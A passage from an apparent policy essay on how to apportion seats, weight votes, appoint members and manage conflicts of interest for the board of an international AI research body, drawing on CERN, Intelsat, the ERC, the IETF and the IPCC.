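The extra seat raises every region's exact share, but it raises large regions' shares by more. Africa's goes from 3.43 to 3.62 and Latin America's from 1.45 to 1.53, so Africa's leftover fraction overtakes Latin America's. Mathematicians call this the Alabama paradox because a clerk at the US Census Office noticed in 1880 that Alabama would lose one of its eight seats if the House of Representatives grew from 299 seats to 300.

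Other methods avoid the paradox by dropping the leftover fractions. Thomas Jefferson's method divides every population by the same number, ignores whatever follows the decimal point, and adjusts the divisor until the whole numbers add up to 20. A divisor of 366 million works for the five regions, but it gives Eastern Europe no seats and Asia-Pacific 13. Asia-Pacific's exact share is 11.47, so even rounding up would give it only 12.

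The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Peyton Young proved that, with four or more regions, no method can always meet two reasonable demands. The first is that every region should get its exact share rounded either up or down. The second is that a region should never lose a seat to another whose population has shrunk relative to its own. The largest remainders method meets the first demand but can fail the second, and Jefferson's method does the opposite.

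They preferred the method of Daniel Webster, a 19th-century American senator. It works like Jefferson's but rounds to the nearest whole number. It can also break the first demand, though it rarely does. For the five regions, it gives the same 20-seat board as largest remainders. Latin America gets one seat on a board of 18 or 19 and two on a board of 20, so it never loses a seat as the board grows.

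For a board this small, the choice between methods usually moves one or two seats, far fewer than the choice between counting states and counting people. Still, if a country lost a seat years later for no reason anyone could explain, the loss could cause a diplomatic incident. The treaty should specify the method, the source of the population figures, and how often to repeat the calculation. Every ten years would probably be enough.

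### Votes in proportion to money

The largest financial contributors often want extra votes as well as seats. CERN gives each state one vote, however much it pays. The main precedent for giving larger contributors more votes is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match the best humans at almost any mental work. The paper was written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

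Each Intelsat member's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the satellites, which the founders estimated from international telephone calls. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of its traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules for admitting new members kept its share from falling below 50.5%.

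A simple majority rule would have let the United States decide everything, but 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States had to persuade at least some Europeans. On some matters, including the budget and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for good. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

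The United States accepted these terms quickly because it wanted a success in the space race, and its partners accepted them because they were temporary. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and created an assembly in which every country had one vote. Founders of an AI body who cannot agree on shares could also start with an interim agreement. They should be careful about how long it lasts, because a country that controls the body in its first years might use it to build the most important models before the agreement ends.

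Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a proposal on this history. Members would buy equity in the project and vote in proportion to it. The United States would hold 52%, and eight other founders would hold 15% between them: Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves, half divided equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the last 23%, but only countries could vote.

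Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The proposal's author calls it a work in progress and concedes that such a small group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks the United States would accept nothing less favourable. That may be right, but on a board, 52% would give one country ten of the 20 seats.

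### A share of votes is not a share of power

A country's share of the votes can be very different from its share of the influence. Suppose country A has 49 votes, B has 49 and C has 2, and a decision needs 51. No country can win alone, but any two can win together, so C has as much power as A or B despite having only 2% of the votes.

A common way to measure this is to list every group of countries that could pass a decision and count how many of those groups would lose if a given country left. Here the winning pairs are A and B, A and C, and B and C, and each pair needs both members. When all three agree, any one could leave and the other two would still win. Each country is therefore essential to two groups, so each has a third of the power.

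If three votes move from B to A, A has 52 votes and wins every time, so B's 46 votes never affect the result. If the threshold then rises to 67, A and B need each other to win, and C's votes don't affect the result.

| Votes of A, B and C | Votes needed | Who can pass a decision | Power of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | 51 | Any two | One-third each |
| 52, 46, 2 | 51 | A alone | All, none, none |
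| 52, 46, 2 | 67 | A and B together | Half, half, none |

Real treaties have contained this mistake. From 1958 to 1973, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, but its vote could never decide whether a proposal from the Commission passed. These proposals needed 12 votes, so Luxembourg's vote would have made a difference only if the other members had cast exactly 11 in favor. That was impossible because each of them had two or four votes, so their total was always even.

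Forethought's shares have a similar weakness. With 52%, the United States would make every ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds, and all nine founders together would have just over that, at 67%. But if companies bought the entire 23% on sale, nobody would vote those shares. Unless the treaty still counted them in the total, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The only remaining check would be the consent of the other founders, which the proposal's summary requires but the attached draft treaty does not.

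In the body proposed here, weighted votes would work best in the council of states. Large contributors could have more votes there on the budget, provided that major decisions also needed the support of a fixed number of countries. No country could then buy control or block everything by refusing to pay. Each scientist on the board should have one vote, because the size of a government's contribution doesn't affect how well its scientist can judge a research programme.

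### More countries than seats

Whatever the formula, at least 173 of the UN's 193 members would have no national on a 20-seat board. The founders can make that easier to accept by limiting how many seats large countries hold and rotating seats among the others.

The simplest way to spread seats among countries is to cap the number of members of each nationality. Without a cap, a regional formula does little for small countries. China and India, which together produce about 46% of the world's AI papers by Hung's count, could easily fill most of the Asia-Pacific seats. The UN's scientific panel on AI allows at most two members of any nationality among its 40, which is equivalent to one on a board of 20. With a cap of one, a strong country's second-best candidate would lose to someone with a weaker record elsewhere, but the effect on the board's quality would probably be small because the world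 has dozens of good candidates.

The treaty must also specify what counts as a member's country, because AI researchers often move between countries and many have two passports. A cap on nationality alone would allow a board of 20 nationalities whose members all worked in California. A second cap of perhaps two or three members per country of employment would prevent that without excluding everyone who had moved abroad.

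Countries can also share a seat. Eight Nordic and Baltic countries share one seat on the executive board of the International Monetary Fund and take turns filling it. The African Union divides Africa's seats on major UN bodies among the continent's five regions, roughly in proportion to how many states each has. Countries that share a seat have a reason to consult one another, although a scientist serving in a personal capacity could not take instructions from them.

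Rotation works best with staggered terms, which end in different years. If members serve four years, five of the 20 seats become vacant each year. Under the mixed formula, one of the five would go to Africa, two to Asia-Pacific and two to the other three groups. The board would always keep 15 experienced members, but a badly balanced board would take several years to correct.

Africa would have four seats for five parts of the continent, so one part would be without a seat at any given time. The table shows how the seats could rotate. The first four members serve terms of one, two, three and four years, and all later members serve four years.

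| Year | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Seat 3 | Seat 4 | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Central | Eastern | Southern | Northern | Western |
| 2 | **Western** | Eastern | Southern | Northern | Central |
| 3 | Western | **Central** | Southern | Northern | Eastern |
| 4 | Western | Central | **Eastern** | Northern | Southern |
| 5 | Western | Central | Eastern | **Southern** | Northern |
| 6 | **Northern** | Central | Eastern | Southern | Western |

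Bold marks a new member. No part of Africa goes without a seat for more than a year at a time, and drawing lots could decide which part waits first. A one-year term is hardly worth a leading scientist's time, so the founders might extend all four initial terms by a year.

Rotating seats among individual countries would be much less useful. One African seat becomes vacant each year, so if 54 countries took strict turns, each would fill a seat once every 54 years. Few governments would value such a distant turn, and the board would have to accept whoever the next country could offer. It is better to give a group of countries the first claim on a vacancy and let that claim lapse, for that term only, if none of their candidates meets the scientific standard.

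## Deciding who appoints the first board

Once the founders have agreed what kind of board they want and how countries will share its seats, someone has to choose its members. For later boards, the founders can specify in the treaty who appoints the members, and staff will be available to run the process. The first board has no predecessor, and its members will write many of the rules that later boards inherit.

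### The regress of appointing power

Suppose the board refuses to give a Brazilian researcher computing time, and she asks why she should accept its decision. She learns that a search committee of respected scientists chose the board, and that another country's research minister chose the committee. She can then ask what gave the minister the right to do so. A board has the right to decide only if its appointers had the right to appoint it, and the same condition applies to whoever appointed them. Philosophers call this a regress because each answer raises the same question.

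Whoever appoints the first board must also be chosen by someone, and founders have to end this regress somewhere. They can rely on a government or institution with enough money and standing that others go along with it. They can also have every member state sign a treaty that names the appointer, so that none can later complain that it never agreed. Or they can use a lottery, whose result nobody controls, although someone still decides who may enter.

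Consent gives a board the strongest right to decide, but it binds only the states that sign, and a government's signature doesn't show that its scientists agree. Legitimacy in the other sense, the belief that the board has this right, is often easier to get. Few applicants for ERC grants could say who appointed the people who chose the ERC's first Scientific Council, and they probably don't mind as long as the grants seem fair. Rival governments will investigate who appointed the people choosing a board, because they have staff to do it.

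### A host government chooses

The quickest way to fill a post is for the host to appoint someone. In November 2023, 29 countries and the European Union attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and agreed to support a scientific report on the most advanced AI systems, without choosing who would lead it. According to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK, as host, had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the report. Bengio is a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

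Three months later, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules. They gave Bengio the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. The UN and each country at the summit could nominate a member of an advisory panel. If the panel disagreed, Bengio decided, and the dissenters could ask for a footnote or an appendix. The UK provided the secretariat.

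A treaty would have taken years, whereas the UK had a chair before the summit ended and planned to publish a first version by mid-2024. A host can also make appointments without controlling the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the independent experts had full discretion over its content.

The arrangement's weakness is that nobody has had to replace it. The UK government (2025) promised to run the secretariat until the countries agreed on a long-term international home, and kept Bengio as chair for 2025. The UK still commissioned the 2026 edition and housed its secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) found a record of Bengio's term as chair running to 31 March 2026 but no record of a renewal.

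Choosing the chair also settled where some of the money went. Kahl reports that in April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. The government's first reason was its "unique relationship" with him as chair. This was practical, since the report needed writers who answered to Bengio and Mila could employ them. Kahl does not accuse him of anything.

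Choosing a famous scientist doesn't necessarily settle the question of who appoints the appointers, even though nobody asks who authorised a Turing Award winner to be an expert. The British statement also cited Bengio's seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. Kahl points out that when one expert holds many posts, outsiders can't tell whether each institution assessed him independently or relied on the others' judgement.

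A host can reasonably appoint the chair of a report that governments are free to ignore. One government would find it much harder to appoint 20 people who control expensive computers and decide which models to train. Neither the United States nor China would accept a board named by the other.

### Governments nominate and vote

Rival states are most likely to accept a method that gives each of them a vote. Governments already elect the scientists who lead the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They also elect the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts who serve in a personal capacity. Each UN member may nominate up to four candidates, no more than two of them its own nationals. The General Assembly then elects 34 members for five-year terms, with a set number from each regional group and no two from the same country.

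When governments elect individual board members, the result often depends on matters unrelated to the candidates. A government may promise to vote for another country's physicist in return for support for its own candidate to a fisheries commission. Small states with few diplomats have less to trade. For its AI panel, the UN avoided contests between individuals by having the Secretary-General propose a complete list, which all states then voted on.

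Governments may also nominate officials instead of scientists. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* has 33 places on the advisory panel, one each for 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Two places had no nominee yet, and only four of the 31 people listed appear as professors or academics. More than half worked for governments, public agencies or international organisations. The United States nominated a lawyer from its Department of Commerce.

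Officials were a reasonable choice for that panel because its members were supposed to promote the report's findings at home, but they would be poorly suited to a board that judges research. If governments nominate the board's members, the treaty should require a research record and exclude serving officials. The International Law Commission's rule on foreign nominees is also worth copying, because it would let a small country with no suitable candidate nominate someone it trusts from elsewhere.

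The United States had a member on the panel in 2025 but is not on IISD's list for the 2026 report. Nothing suggests that the method of appointment was the reason. Still, a country that has only nominated an adviser can leave easily and has less to lose than one that has signed a treaty and won an election.

### A search committee proposes

In 2005 the European Commission needed scientists to run the ERC, which did not yet legally exist. Janez Potočnik, the commissioner for research, convened an Identification Committee and asked Chris Patten to chair it, according to Times Higher Education's *Preparatory work underway for a European Research Council* (2005). Patten was chancellor of Oxford University and a former European commissioner. The other four members were a sociologist and three natural scientists, who worked in Italy, France, Estonia and Germany.

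The committee first asked nine European organisations of academies, universities, research funders and industry what sort of people the council needed. All nine replied, and the ERC Identification Committee's *Interim Report* (2005) found broad agreement on these criteria:

- Each member should have an undisputed reputation as a research leader and, in general, be a current or recent researcher. The committee would also consider younger scientists.
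- Together, members should cover the sciences, engineering, social sciences and humanities, but none should act as the representative of a discipline.
- Members should include people who had worked in more than one country, and some should come from outside Europe.
- Everyone should serve in a personal capacity, independently of political, governmental and industrial interests.

The committee limited the council to about 20 people, partly to discourage what it called a "juste retour" mentality, the expectation that each country should get back what it puts in. The EU had 25 member states at the time, so some would not have a seat.

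It then asked the same organisations for names and accepted suggestions from others. According to the ERC Identification Committee's *Final Report* (2005), about 40 bodies nominated nearly 300 people. The committee judged candidates individually to make a shortlist, then looked for the most balanced combination, which required finding a few candidates itself. The process took five meetings, and the Commission announced the 22 members on 18 July, less than six months after the committee first met.

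The names in CORDIS's *ERC Scientific Council announced* show how well the committee met its own criteria. The 22 members came from 17 countries, with at most two from each, and five were women. Of the ten countries that had joined the EU the year before, only the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland had a member. The committee had wanted some members from outside Europe, but nobody was listed under a non-European country. Michał Kleiber, the Polish member, was his country's science minister at the time, which is hard to reconcile with independence from government. Two others, Helga Nowotny and Norbert Kroó, sat on the Commission's own research advisory board.

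The Commission had also appointed the committee that chose the council, and Patten had left the Commission only a few months earlier, so a determined critic could have found some political influence. But the council soon had a reputation for independence, and its later members were willing to force out a president whom the Commission employed. The committee probably helped by consulting widely and choosing people whose standing did not depend on the appointment. It also helped that the Commission announced the council well before the ERC was due to start work in 2007, so that governments still negotiating the ERC's budget could see who would spend it (Times Higher Education, *Scientific Council of the European Research Council announced*, 2005).

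Patten's committee recommended that a similar committee, independent of both the council and the Commission, choose later members. CORDIS's *ERC identification committee named* reports that Potočnik appointed a second committee under Eero Vuorio, a Finnish scientist. The 2014 committee was not completely separate from the council, since Horizon 2020 Projects' *Scientists decide ERC leadership* lists Hans-Joachim Freund, one of the council's 22 founding members, among its members. A former member knows what the job requires but may prefer people like his old colleagues. A rule that former members must wait ten years before joining a search committee would have excluded Freund.

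This method would be harder to use for a global AI body, because no institution has the standing with China and the United States that the Commission had with EU members. Commercial arbitration offers another model. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third to preside. If the parties can't agree on who should make a missing appointment, the widely used UN arbitration rules let the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague designate someone to do it. The founding states could appoint a search committee in the same way, with an outsider to make any appointment on which they deadlock.

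### Academies and learned societies elect

The International Science Council's members nominate and elect its governing board. These members are mainly national academies, research councils and international unions for particular disciplines. Two older organisations merged to form the council in 2018, so it already had an electorate when it chose its first board.

An AI research body could have the same academies elect its first board. Academies know which scientists are respected in their countries. Most were founded long before the debate over AI, so governments can't have created them to influence this vote. Many also stay in contact with each other when their governments do not.

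But most academies choose their own members, usually late in a scientist's career, and women are a minority in nearly all of them. Some are part of the state, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which answers to China's cabinet. AI researchers do much of their work in companies and present it at conferences, so academies could easily elect a board of distinguished physicists and chemists instead of AI researchers.

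The number of learned societies in a field is also a poor measure of the field's importance. Besides the nine organisations that Patten's committee consulted, 34 others sent it nominations. About a third of these dealt with medicine or biology, including two for diabetes alone. Economists had one association, as did theoretical computer scientists. This imbalance did no harm because a committee weighed the names. If each organisation had cast a vote, diabetes researchers would have had twice as many votes as economists.

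Elections are also bad at producing a balanced board. Each academy might sensibly vote for the strongest machine-learning researchers it knows, and the board would then have no one who understands security. Academies and scientific unions are more useful for nominating candidates, with another body choosing among their nominees.

### Members choose their successors

The first board has no existing members to appoint it, but founders may be tempted to let it appoint all later boards. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee largely worked this way until 2023. Current members know the work and can recruit quickly, and ministers have little chance to interfere.

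The danger is that a majority can make itself permanent. Suppose 14 members of a 20-member board want the laboratory to concentrate on building larger models, and six would rather study the safety of existing ones. New members need two-thirds of the votes, which the 14 have. If five seats fall vacant each year and the 14 always choose people who agree with them, the other six will be gone within four years. This can happen without anyone planning it, because people tend to think that those who share their views have good judgement.

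The engineers who write the Internet's technical standards have tried this method. Until 1992, the chair of their senior committee, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), appointed new members with the consent of the existing members. That year the IAB backed a replacement for the Internet's basic protocol without the agreement of the engineers who would have to make it work. Many of them protested, and the reforms that followed ended the leaders' power to appoint new leaders.

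### A committee drawn by lot chooses

Those engineers work together in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open organisation without formal membership. It now gives the choice to a nominating committee of ten volunteers, drawn by lot each year. The committee interviews candidates and proposes one person for each vacant leadership post, but it does not run the IETF.

The governing document is by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, in *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*. The eligibility rule is newer and comes from Duke (2023), in *Nominating Committee Eligibility*. Together, they set out the following procedure:

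1. The president of the Internet Society, a related non-profit, appoints a chair, who runs the committee but has no vote on candidates.
2. People volunteer. They must have attended three of the last five IETF meetings, in person or online, or chaired or been secretary of a working group in the last three years, or written at least two IETF documents in the last five. Current leaders cannot volunteer.
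3. The chair publishes the list of volunteers and draws ten at random. If a name would give one employer a third place, the chair skips it.
4. Anyone in the community has at least a week to challenge the draw.
5. The committee invites nominations, gathers opinions and chooses. Its own members cannot take any of the posts they are filling.
6. Another body reviews each choice. It can reject a candidate, but the committee picks the replacement.

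Nobody, including the chair, should be able to rig the draw. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) solved this by using numbers from outside the IETF, such as lottery results. For July 2026, the chair announced the sources in advance, including the New Zealand Lotto, the American Powerball and EuroMillions (IETF, *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process*, 2026). A public formula scrambles the winning numbers into one very large number, divides it by the number of volunteers and uses the remainder to pick a name. With 300 volunteers, a remainder of 57 might mean the 58th person on the list. The formula then scrambles the numbers differently for the next place. Anyone with the list and the lottery results can repeat the calculation.

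An organisation could still try to flood the pool with its own people. If A volunteers are working together and L are not, the chance that the allies get at least six of the ten places is:

P = [C(A,6)·C(L,4) + C(A,7)·C(L,3) + C(A,8)·C(L,2) + C(A,9)·L + C(A,10)] ÷ C(A+L,10)

C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k people from n. The top line is the number of committees the allies would control, and the bottom line is the number of possible committees. Duke calculates that with 300 honest volunteers and no limit per employer, the attacker would need 365 allies to raise the chance of control above half.

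With the limit of two, three organisations would have to conspire and each win both its places. Duke estimates that they would need 771 volunteers between them. That seems too high, because the rules require names that exceed the limit to be skipped, which leaves more chances for the conspiring organisations that have not yet won both places. A calculation based on the actual procedure gives about 575. Either way, people would notice several hundred strangers turning up at three meetings over at least eight months.

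The limit still allows some kinds of concentration. Six of the ten members listed in Mishra (2026), *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers*, work for makers of network equipment: two for different Huawei companies, the most the rule allows, and one each for Cisco, Ericsson, Nokia and ZTE. Nobody challenged the first round of the draw, and the result may simply reflect who volunteers. BTW Media's *The NomCom lottery and the insider pool* makes the related criticism that a lottery distributes chances fairly among the people in the pool but does not settle who gets into it.

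For an AI body, the main difficulty would be the pool of volunteers. If each region supplied volunteers in proportion to its AI papers, a randomly drawn committee of ten would have nobody from sub-Saharan Africa almost 90% of the time, based on Stanford HAI's figures and excluding papers of unknown origin. The founders could avoid this by drawing two members from each of the five UN regional groups, with no more than one per country or employer. Governments would still argue about who was eligible, but they would have to do so before anyone knew whom the rule would favour.

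The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) settles who appoints the appointers by having existing bodies help select one another's members. A nominating committee, whose voting members are chosen by lottery, selects candidates for the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) and for the group that manages the standards work. The Internet Society's trustees review the committee's choices for the IAB, and the IAB reviews its choices for the standards group. The IAB also helps choose the trustees. This works well for an established institution, but a new one has no existing bodies to make the first appointments.

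### Comparing the methods

| Who chooses | Independence | Speed | Openness to capture | Acceptability to rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host government | Low at first; higher if members can't be removed | Days or weeks | High: one government decides | Low for a board with real power |
| Governments, by election | Low to moderate | Usually months | Moderate: blocs can trade votes | High |
| Search committee | High, if its convener stays out | Under six months for the ERC | Moderate: depends on who picks the committee | Moderate; higher if rivals choose the committee together |
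| Academies and societies | Moderate: some belong to the state | Months, or longer if they wait for an assembly | Moderate: favours fields with many societies | Moderate |
| Sitting members | High from governments, low from one another | Weeks or months | High once a faction has enough votes | Low, unless rivals trust the first board |
| Committee drawn by lot | High | About ten months at the IETF | Low in a large pool with a limit per employer | Moderate to high with equal regional shares |

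The ratings are judgements based on a few cases, most of them from Europe or from a single profession. The speeds are also not quite comparable. Patten's committee filled 22 seats once. The IETF's 2025–26 timetable ran from a call for volunteers on 8 May to final confirmations by 6 March, with the first two months spent forming the committee.

No method is best by every criterion, but the founders can combine them. Academies and scientific unions could nominate a large pool of people willing to serve on a search committee, and a public lottery could draw ten of them, two from each region. The founding states would agree on a non-voting chair, and an outside authority would name one if they failed to agree within 60 days. The committee would propose a slate of 20 board members. The council of states could reject the whole slate by a two-thirds vote but could not replace individual names.

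A deadline for the states' vote would also help. When an IETF post falls vacant in mid-term, the reviewing body has two weeks to reject the committee's choice; otherwise the choice stands. Sixty days would be more realistic for governments. Under the same rule, a state that dislikes the slate would have to find allies to reject it, and could not block it by failing to reply.

This would stop the regress at the treaty, where every founding state has consented to the procedure before knowing its result. It would be slower than Patten's committee and would probably take most of a year.

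### An interim board

Someone has to look after the body during that year. An interim board can rent offices, hire temporary staff and help the search committee. It can also write the first rules, so that permanent members don't write rules that benefit themselves. If permanent members drafted the rules on conflicts of interest, for instance, they would be deciding which of their own shares and consulting jobs to give up.

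The ERC began with something close to an interim board. Before its founding law passed, the Scientific Council advised the Commission and helped design the grants and the system for judging proposals. The ERC Identification Committee expected this work to take members about two days a month, without a salary. This gave the council an early start but did not separate designing the organization from governing it, because the same 22 people went on to govern. The committee wanted them to stay for up to four years so that they could see the first results of their decisions, an advantage that an interim board gives up.

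The loss matters less for the ERC, which can redesign its grants every year, than it would for an AI laboratory, where early choices of site, supplier and director are expensive to reverse. An interim AI board should therefore have no power to make these choices, set the research programme, train a frontier model or sign a contract that lasts longer than the board does. Its members should not be allowed to join the first permanent board, much as the IETF bars members of its nominating committee from the posts the committee fills. This rule would put off ambitious mid-career scientists, but retired laboratory directors could do the job well.

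The regress applies to the interim board too, since someone must appoint it. But appointing a board with less power requires less justification, so the host government could reasonably name about seven people to do limited work for 12 months. Other founders would need only a right to object to individual names.

Temporary arrangements tend to last. The British secretariat for the AI Safety Report has lasted, and Intelsat's interim agreements ran for nine years. Even with a fixed end date, a country that liked the interim board could delay its replacement and then ask for an extension. The treaty should therefore also say that if the states have not voted by that date, the search committee's latest slate takes office.

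## Inviting candidates and checking their conflicts of interest

A search committee of ten people will know only a small fraction of the world's AI researchers. It needs a public call to reach scientists its members have never met, and a way to find out which candidates have ties that could bias their judgement.

### Writing the call

Researchers read the criteria to decide whether applying is worth their time, so the wording affects who applies. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sought 60 experts to help enforce the AI Act. It listed eight fields in which candidates could qualify, all concerning general-purpose models, such as testing what a model can do or protecting it from theft. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* covered a much wider range of fields, including agriculture, ethics and international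 law. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists, among others, a scholar of children's rights and a physicist who studies radiation in space.

The criteria for choosing a research body's board members should match the decisions the board will make. Candidates might have to show that they have led a large research project, judged other people's proposals or managed a dangerous technology safely. The Commission accepted either a doctorate or equivalent experience, which is sensible in a field where some good engineers never finished a PhD. Requiring a minimum number of citations would be a mistake, because citations build up with age and come more easily in crowded fields. Before anyone applies, the committee should also publish the weight of each criterion, so that it can't change the weights later to suit a favourite.

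Self-nomination reaches scientists no academy would have thought of. But a successful laboratory director who would accept an invitation might never nominate themselves, especially if a rejection could become known. Nominations by others bring in such people but favour the well connected. The committee can accept both, provided every nominee agrees to stand and completes the same form.

Governments can also restrict who applies to an open call. Any scientist could apply online for the UN's panel, but Algerian researchers had to go through their ministry first, according to the University of Jijel's *Call for applications independent international scientific panel on AI*. Each regional conference could put forward seven applications and the national research directorate ten, and a senior ministry official would approve them before researchers applied online. The search committee can't prevent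 this, but it can state in the call that government backing gives applicants no advantage. It can also keep applicants' names confidential until it has a shortlist, to protect those who apply without permission.

More than 2,600 people applied for the UN panel's 40 seats. If a ten-person committee received that many applications and two members spent 15 minutes each on every one, each member would have 130 hours of reading. Staff will therefore have to screen the applications first, and they should check only facts, such as whether a candidate led the project she describes.

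The UN accepted applications only in English, while the Commission accepted any official EU language. AI researchers publish mostly in English, so an English-only form would lose fewer good candidates than it would in law or history. It still puts off people who read English papers comfortably but would struggle to describe their leadership in English. Machine translation makes it easy to accept applications in other languages. Advertising the call in those languages probably matters more, because people need to hear about the post before they can apply.

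Pay has a larger effect. The UN does not pay members of its panel, whereas the Commission pays members of its panel when it appoints them to draft or contribute to an opinion. An unpaid post suits people whose employers can afford to lend them, which in practice means large companies and rich universities. If board work took four days a month, a member would spend more than a fifth of her working year on it, and a lecturer with a heavy teaching load could not accept.

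The research body should therefore pay the member's university for her time, so that the university can hire someone to teach her courses. At €150,000 for a full-time post, this would cost about €650,000 a year for 20 members, which is less than half a per cent of the annual private funding pledged to EFAI. The council of states should set a single rate for all members, so that the director cannot use the payments to reward helpful ones.

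Even a generous call may bring few applications from some regions. The committee could set a minimum in advance, perhaps five qualified candidates for each vacancy. If a region falls short at the deadline, the call would stay open there for another month while the committee looks for more candidates. It could write to networks such as the Deep Learning Indaba and Masakhane, which bring together African AI researchers. Vukosi Marivate, who sits on the UN's panel, co-founded both. Searchers tend to look where they already have contacts, so the people they find should be scored like everyone else.

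The Commission also keeps a reserve list of qualified candidates it did not appoint. Such a list would help a board that fills five seats a year, particularly when a conflict of interest forces someone to withdraw late.

### Telling a conflict from a strong opinion

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) worked for two decades without a policy on conflicts of interest. In 2010 critics found errors in its latest assessment, including a false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Some newspapers also accused its chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, of profiting from his work advising companies. An accountancy firm found no evidence that he had gained personally, but the IPCC had no rules of its own for judging the matter. The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council recommended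 a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy for both leaders and authors, and the IPCC adopted one in 2011.

The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) defines a conflict of interest as a current financial, professional or other interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. It distinguishes this from bias, a strongly held point of view.

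A scientist who has spent ten years warning that AI could escape human control has a bias in this sense, but she has no conflict of interest unless she stands to gain from the decision. Excluding everyone like her would leave a board of people who had never thought hard about the subject, so the remedy for bias is to appoint members who disagree with one another.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel's first report gives most attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity. A disclosure form would not help, because these research interests are already well known.

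### From disclosure to recusal

A procedure for conflicts could have six steps:

1. **Disclosure.** Every candidate sends in a declaration with the application. The Commission's form covers the past five years of jobs, consulting, unpaid posts and research support. It also covers patents, close relatives' interests, and current shareholdings that exceed €10,000 or carry at least 5% of the votes in a company. The Commission rejects anyone who leaves it incomplete.
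2. **Grading.** A conflict committee of perhaps three people, none of them on the board or the search committee, judges how much each tie could affect the board's decisions.
3. **Decision.** The conflict committee clears the candidate, restricts what she may do, or excludes her unless she ends the tie.
4. **Public comment.** The search committee publishes its proposed names and their declarations before the council of states votes.
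5. **Publication.** The declarations of appointed members stay online for as long as they serve.
6. **Renewal.** Members complete a new form every year and report any important change within 30 days.

The Commission tells applicants that a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict. When it does find one, it can still appoint the person but keep her out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes. The research body could use a scale like this:

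| Tie | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Current job or paid consultancy at a company that builds AI models or sells AI chips | Exclusion unless the candidate gives it up |
| Government post that involves taking a minister's instructions | Exclusion unless the candidate gives it up |
| Shares worth more than €10,000 in such a company | Sale; recusal until then |
| Job at such a company in the past two years | Recusal from decisions that affect it |
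| Company grant or free computing for the member's own research group | Recusal, and no new support during the term |
| Partner, parent or child who works for such a company | Recusal from decisions that affect it |
| Company money for another department of the member's university | Disclosure only |

Shares will cause the most trouble. Many AI researchers hold part of their wealth in shares of private companies, which they cannot easily sell. Transferring them to a trustee does not help if the trustee cannot sell them either, because the board member still knows what she owns.

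A recused member should leave the room, receive no papers on the matter and not discuss it with colleagues. Recusal works only if few members need it at once. If eight of the 20 members hold grants from the same chip company, only 12 can choose the supplier of the laboratory's computers, and seven votes decide the contract. The conflict committee should therefore tell the search committee how many candidates have ties to the same organization.

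The World Health Organization (WHO) has invited public comment on candidates. Its first international team on the origins of Covid-19 included Peter Daszak, whose organisation had passed American research money to a laboratory in Wuhan, and critics attacked the team's independence. When the WHO set up a permanent advisory group on the origins of new pathogens in 2021, it proposed 26 scientists from more than 700 applicants and gave the public two weeks to comment on the names before confirming them.

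A two-week comment period gives a former colleague or a journalist time to point out a consulting job that a candidate forgot to mention, but it also leaves time for an organised campaign against someone whose country or opinions are unpopular. The conflict committee should consider only comments that identify a specific tie and offer some evidence, and should let the candidate reply. It can then correct a mistake in private, before the candidate joins the board and has a reputation to defend.

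International bodies differ on what to publish afterwards. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts members' forms in a searchable database, the WHO discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Confidentiality probably encourages fuller answers, but it requires outsiders to trust the reviewers, which rival governments are unlikely to do when the board controls expensive computers. Publishing the forms is the better choice for the research body, with sums given in broad bands and relatives' names left out. The Commission publishes its experts' declarations but takes technical measures to keep them out of search results, which is a reasonable compromise for people who are not politicians.

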